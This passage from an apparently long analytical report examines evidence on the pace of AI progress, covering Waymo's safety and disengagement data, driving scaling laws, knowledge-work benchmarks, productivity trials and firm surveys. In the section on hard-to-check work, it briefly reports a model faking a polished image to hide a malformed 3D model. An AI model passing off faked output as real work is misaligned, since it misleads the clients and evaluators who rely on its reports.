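| April to June 2026 | 47.5 million | +7% |

Including Atlanta, the total reached 271 million miles in June. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that it had passed 300 million by late October. By then Waymo operated in 15 American cities, so some of the growth had probably shifted to cities the table doesn't cover. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026.

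These figures mostly measure how many cars Waymo has, where regulators let it operate and how many people want a ride. A company could double its rides by buying more cars, without improving its software. Rides and miles can even move in opposite directions. Hubbard found that in California, miles rose by 18% in the third quarter of 2026 while rides fell by 3%, because cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

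### Whether the driving is getting safer

Crashes per mile are a better measure of driving. Waymo compares its rate with police-reported crashes in the same areas, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The headline results seem to improve steadily. A peer-reviewed study of about 57 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's page gave 92% for the miles up to December 2025 and 95% for those up to June 2026. But these are running totals, in which old miles can hide recent changes, and the number of serious crashes is tiny. Subtracting one edition of the page from the next gives the crashes added in the first half of 2026:

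| Type of crash | Up to December 2025 (171 million miles) | Added by June 2026 (101 million miles) | Reduction against humans, before | Reduction against humans, added miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 122 | 61 | 82% | 83% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 48 | 32 | 83% | 80% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0 | 92% | 100% |

These are new calculations from Waymo's rounded percentages, and the added miles include some that Waymo drove in Atlanta before 2026.

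Waymo's rate of injury crashes fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles. The human rate for the same mix of streets also fell, from 3.90 to 3.56, so Waymo was probably driving more on safer streets, and its advantage over people hardly changed. Crashes in which an airbag opened became slightly more frequent. The most impressive figure is zero serious crashes in 101 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 20. At Waymo's earlier rate, though, the expected number was only 1.8, with a 17% chance of none. Some recent serious crashes may also be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it has the police report.

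The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do, but they show no clear change in that advantage over six months. There were so few crashes that a modest improvement could easily go undetected.

Independent work also finds an advantage, but a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four markets. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. This measure includes minor crashes, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's injury figures. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

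The newest data from California are mixed. Waymo's cars had about 10 collisions per million miles in the second quarter of 2026, counting even the lightest contact, and 6 in the third, the lowest rate of the seven quarters on record. But they needed help from Waymo's remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. If the software had become much better at handling unusual situations, we'd expect it to need help less often.

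### Disengagements and Tesla

The longest series comes from California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. In Waymo's reports, the average distance between disengagements rose from roughly 1,200 miles in 2015 to 5,000 in 2016 and 13,000 in 2019, or a doubling about every 14 months. It rose to 30,000 miles in 2020 and fell to 8,000 in 2021.

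The software can't have become nearly four times worse in a year. Companies decide which takeovers they have to report, and they can lower the rate by testing on easier roads or raise it by trying new ones. Suppose a company drives 9,000 easy miles with one disengagement and 1,000 hard miles with four. It averages one per 2,000 miles. If it doubles its hard miles the next year and nothing else changes, the average falls to one per 1,222 miles. The reports also mostly cover cars with test drivers, so they are less informative about a company once its best software drives without one.

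METR's rough estimate of a 20-month doubling time is for the driver-assistance system Tesla sells, which a person must supervise. In June 2025, Tesla also opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in each car who could stop it. Miles driven with an employee aboard can't be added to a driverless record, because the employee may have prevented crashes. Tesla withholds most of the descriptions in its crash reports as confidential. No public record of its robotaxis seems detailed enough to calculate a rate of improvement in safety.

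### How error falls with compute

Crash data are too sparse to show the pace of improvement, but a Waymo study measured it under controlled conditions. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how eight road users would move. Each model took the last five seconds of a scene as input and predicted the next 11 as a series of small movements, much as a language model predicts text token by token. The data covered 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human test drivers.

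The loss fell predictably as compute increased:

loss = *a* × compute^*b* + *L*∞

The exponent *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is a floor that more compute can't remove. If *b* were −0.1, an illustrative value, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 21%, and halving that part would take 1,024 times the compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, each halving would take about 4.6 years. Under a law of this kind, steady exponential growth in compute produces steady progress. Progress would speed up only if compute grew faster or researchers found a better method.

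A lower loss matters only if the car also drives better, and earlier studies often found that it didn't. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted the models to steer a car through simulated scenes of 30 seconds. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell as compute increased, but the compute budgets spanned only a little over a factor of 100, which is too narrow a range to establish an exact law for failures. The floor is also uncertain, because it could come from the limited data and the simple description of each scene rather than from real unpredictability in traffic.

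The best model for a given amount of compute was about 50 times smaller than a language model would be, and needed correspondingly more data. With ten times the compute, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and used 2.8 times as many training examples. This could create a feedback loop in which a larger fleet records more traffic, the extra data improves the models, and better models let the company expand again. When the researchers excluded the test drivers' own paths and trained only on the surrounding traffic, ten observed miles helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, and each further cut in the loss requires a larger increase in data than the last.

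### General models in cars

Advances in language models could carry over to driving through shared methods, shared models, or both. Sharing methods works, since Waymo's forecasting models use the transformer and treat movements as tokens. EMMA, a research model Waymo described in 2024, is built on Google's Gemini and turns camera images and written instructions into a planned path. It did well on public driving tests, but it could process only a few images at a time, used no laser or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power.

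A car has to react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which favours small models. Large general models may help more outside the car, for instance by labelling recordings, creating rare situations for simulators or training smaller models. Waymo hasn't said how much a better version of Gemini reduces its crash rate, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### A long delay or steady progress

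Early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to driverless cars within five years. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. During the boom, eWeek suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if it kept growing at the same rate, but the number that February was a little over 400,000.

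Progress may have stalled for a decade and then taken off, or the software may have improved steadily all along without increasing the number of driverless rides until the cars were safe enough to drive alone. Suppose a company needs a million miles between serious failures before it can remove the driver. If it starts at 1,000 miles and doubles that distance every 20 months, it will need ten doublings, or almost 17 years. After 15 years, it will be more than halfway to the target and still have no driverless rides. Two years later, it can expand as fast as it can buy cars, even though the software kept improving at the same rate throughout.

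The second reading fits the evidence better. The disengagement reports, though flawed, show large improvements years before most people could take a driverless ride. Weekly rides then grew 25-fold in two years, but the crash data don't suggest that safety improved nearly that fast. The forecasters' main error was probably underestimating how reliable a driverless car has to be, since a car that handles 99% of trips without help is still far from one that can go a million miles between serious failures.

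The expansion also depends on outside money. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Infobae. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Even if rides had kept doubling every five months, investors would have been paying for much of that growth, so the acceleration would not have been self-sustaining.

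## Knowledge work

Knowledge work includes accounting, law, design and programming, whose products are mostly documents, plans or code. Someone can usually check an AI system's draft before relying on it, so a mistake does less harm than it would in driving. The evidence on AI in these jobs comes from tests based on real tasks, studies of people at work, and surveys of firms. Test scores have risen quickly, but the gains are smaller on measures closer to what firms sell.

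### Two tests based on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work, with 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert seven hours on average. One task, described in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), is to prepare a price quote for a client of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a price list and international health standards.

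For 220 of the tasks, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences in score don't mean much.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won or tied 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. When the test came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

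GDPval supplies all the necessary information in advance and leaves out work that involves talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or drawing on unwritten knowledge, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of these jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already finished, most of them from the platform Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

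The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, mostly cheap ones that made up 1.2% of the total value. Across all agents, about 46% of submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the result as 16.1% in July 2026. This is a large improvement, but a client would still reject about five out of six of the model's projects.

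### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval but only about 4% on the RLI. Brand and Burnham give several reasons for the gap. GDPval mostly asks for text, spreadsheets and slides, while most RLI projects involve images, sound, video or 3D models, which language models handle less well. RLI projects are also real commissions, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test.

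RLI projects took people 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Models can quickly do some jobs that take people a long time, such as coding, but may be unable to do a shorter one, such as transcribing music. A third test, APEX-Agents, also suggests that length isn't the main reason. Its banking, consulting and legal tasks take about two hours, yet the best model scored 30% in February 2026. That comparison is less clear, because the designers used language models to make the tasks harder.

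This work is also hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom when its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge can't detect without opening the 3D file. Much of this work therefore still lacks the fast, reliable scoring that an evolutionary search needs.

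### How fast the test scores are rising

The formula used earlier for test results can also be solved for ability. If the difficulty is 0, ability is ln(score / (1 − score)). Comparing abilities this way is fairer than comparing scores in percentage points.

| Test and period | Best score | Points per month | Ability units per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 15 months before launch | 13.7% to 47.6% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
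| GDPval, launch to February 2026 | 47.6% to 74% | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| RLI, October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5% to 4.2% | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| RLI, February to July 2026 | 4.2% to 15.8% | 2.3 | 0.29 |

These are new calculations with approximate dates. On both tests, ability rose about twice as fast in the second period as in the first, which would be acceleration if the conditions had stayed the same.

Testing conditions on the RLI changed over time. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount. Some of the increase in scores therefore came from better tools and more computing. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude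 Opus 4.8 (8.3%) in the same round of tests, so the model itself probably made a large difference, even allowing for its bigger budget.

GDPval's earlier period begins before the first reasoning models, so the faster progress in its second period may reflect the same one-time jump seen in the ECI. Developers could also target the test once OpenAI had published it. Patwardhan and colleagues described the progress of OpenAI's models up to the test's launch as roughly linear.

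The company Artificial Analysis has scored newer models on a version of GDPval that compares models with each other instead of with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was more than 100 rating points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The lead shows that the models are still improving, but not how much better they are than a professional.

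### Trials with experienced programmers

A model can do well on a test and still not help people work faster. METR studied this in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

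METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. Only ten programmers took part in both trials, and METR calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of the change. If the estimates are right, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster would be a big improvement in less than a year.

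The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a programmer has four tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 with it, and a fifth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves the fifth task out of a trial that measures how much time AI saves, the measured saving is 10% instead of 50%. As AI gets better, more people may avoid working without it, so a trial that lets them leave tasks out could miss an acceleration entirely.

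An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favored a high figure.

The reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times come from METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. METR asked how much more value people produced with AI, because time saved can be misleading. For example, AI might let a researcher build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but the chart may add little value if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it. Self-reports are a weak check on the trials, since METR has found that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

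### A company that doubled its code changes

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

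Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI. Using same-month comparisons with coworkers, He and colleagues estimated a 46% gain for developers who had started using AI. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

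The gain seemed to grow over time. In one analysis it was 1.51 times after three months of use, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. Developers may have become better at using the tools, or the tools may have improved. The researchers tried to measure the effect of each new model, but could not separate the two explanations because a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

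The company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856. Pull requests rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some of that money may have paid for larger changes, since the typical pull request almost doubled in size over a slightly longer period. Even so, the returns on extra spending seem to have fallen.

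Code review became the bottleneck because pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to check. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but problems that make code harder to maintain can take much longer to appear.

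Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

### From code to finished software

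More code doesn't always lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured commits, which are saved sets of changes, across three generations of AI tools:

| Tools adopted so far | Commits compared with no AI | Gain over the previous generation |
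|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 1.4 times | 40% |
| Interactive coding agents | 2.4 times | 71% |
| Autonomous coding agents | 2.8 times | 17% |

The last column is a new calculation. The newest tools added the smallest percentage gain, which does not suggest acceleration, but people had less time to learn to use them.

The increase was much smaller at later stages of software development. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, coding activity rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps in app stores rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. Some of the extra apps may serve a few people very well, but on average they don't seem to have attracted much new demand.

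Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI substitutes poorly for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays constant, 2.8 times as much AI effort raises output by 24%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

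### What firms report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues report in *Firm Data on AI* that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Their survey reached almost 6,000 senior managers in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. About 69% of businesses used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

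In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This figure could miss some progress, because a company whose gain grew from 1% to 5% of earnings would count the same in both years. Still, it suggests that few additional companies were benefiting.

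The share of firms using AI has risen steadily in US Census Bureau surveys, from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that compound rate, it would double in about 28 months. The Census figure is much lower than the 69% in the executive survey, probably because the surveys asked different questions of different kinds of firms, so only changes within each series are informative.

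### Why output lags behind capability

Work often has to pass through several steps, and the slowest one limits total output. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If AI doubles the writing speed, 200 changes reach the reviewers but only 120 get through, so output rises by 20%. Doubling the writing speed again, to 400 changes a week, would add nothing. If AI then became good enough to take over the reviews, output could jump from 120 to 400. This would look like a sudden acceleration, even if the models had been improving at a steady rate.

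Meetings, legal approval and decisions about what to build can limit output in the same way. A better model may not help much with these steps, because they often involve people reaching agreement or taking responsibility for the result.

Firms also have to change how they work. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a major new technology requires investments that official statistics mostly miss, such as training and new procedures. The cost of these investments lowers measured productivity at first. Later, the investments raise output, and measured productivity rises faster than the technology alone would explain.

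Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In years 1 and 2, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures for AI, and this is worth ten units a year to the firm. The others become 10% more productive in year 2, and everyone is 20% more productive than at the start by year 3:

| Year | Employees doing their usual work | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
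|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | 109 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Measured output falls by 10%, then rises by 10% and 21%. With the redesign included, growth is 0%, 9% and 10%. The measured figures understate the benefits at first and then overstate how quickly they grow.

Productivity gains from computers were also delayed. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as Fortune recounts. Research has found that computers raised productivity only when firms also reorganized their work and trained people. However, this pattern of early costs and later gains, called the J-curve, is hard to test early on because a technology that never pays off would also start with high costs and little measured benefit.

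### Whether the surveys are out of date

One objection to the firm surveys is that they mostly describe older models. The executives answered around the end of 2025 about the previous three years, when the best agents still failed more than 95% of RLI projects. In a study by He and colleagues, developers needed about nine months of use to double their output, so a survey from that time would miss most of the benefit of tools adopted in late 2025. This is a good reason not to treat the nine-in-ten figure as a forecast. The objection is weaker against McKinsey's later result, although companies' earnings also take time to respond.

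Another reply is that customers wouldn't pay so much for AI if it didn't help them. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and *The Business Times* put it at over $40 billion in August 2026. Revenue grew roughly threefold per year in both periods, which is very fast but not clearly accelerating. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI tool grew far faster than the number of pull requests.

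Yotzov and colleagues report that the executives expect more from AI in future, with an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.
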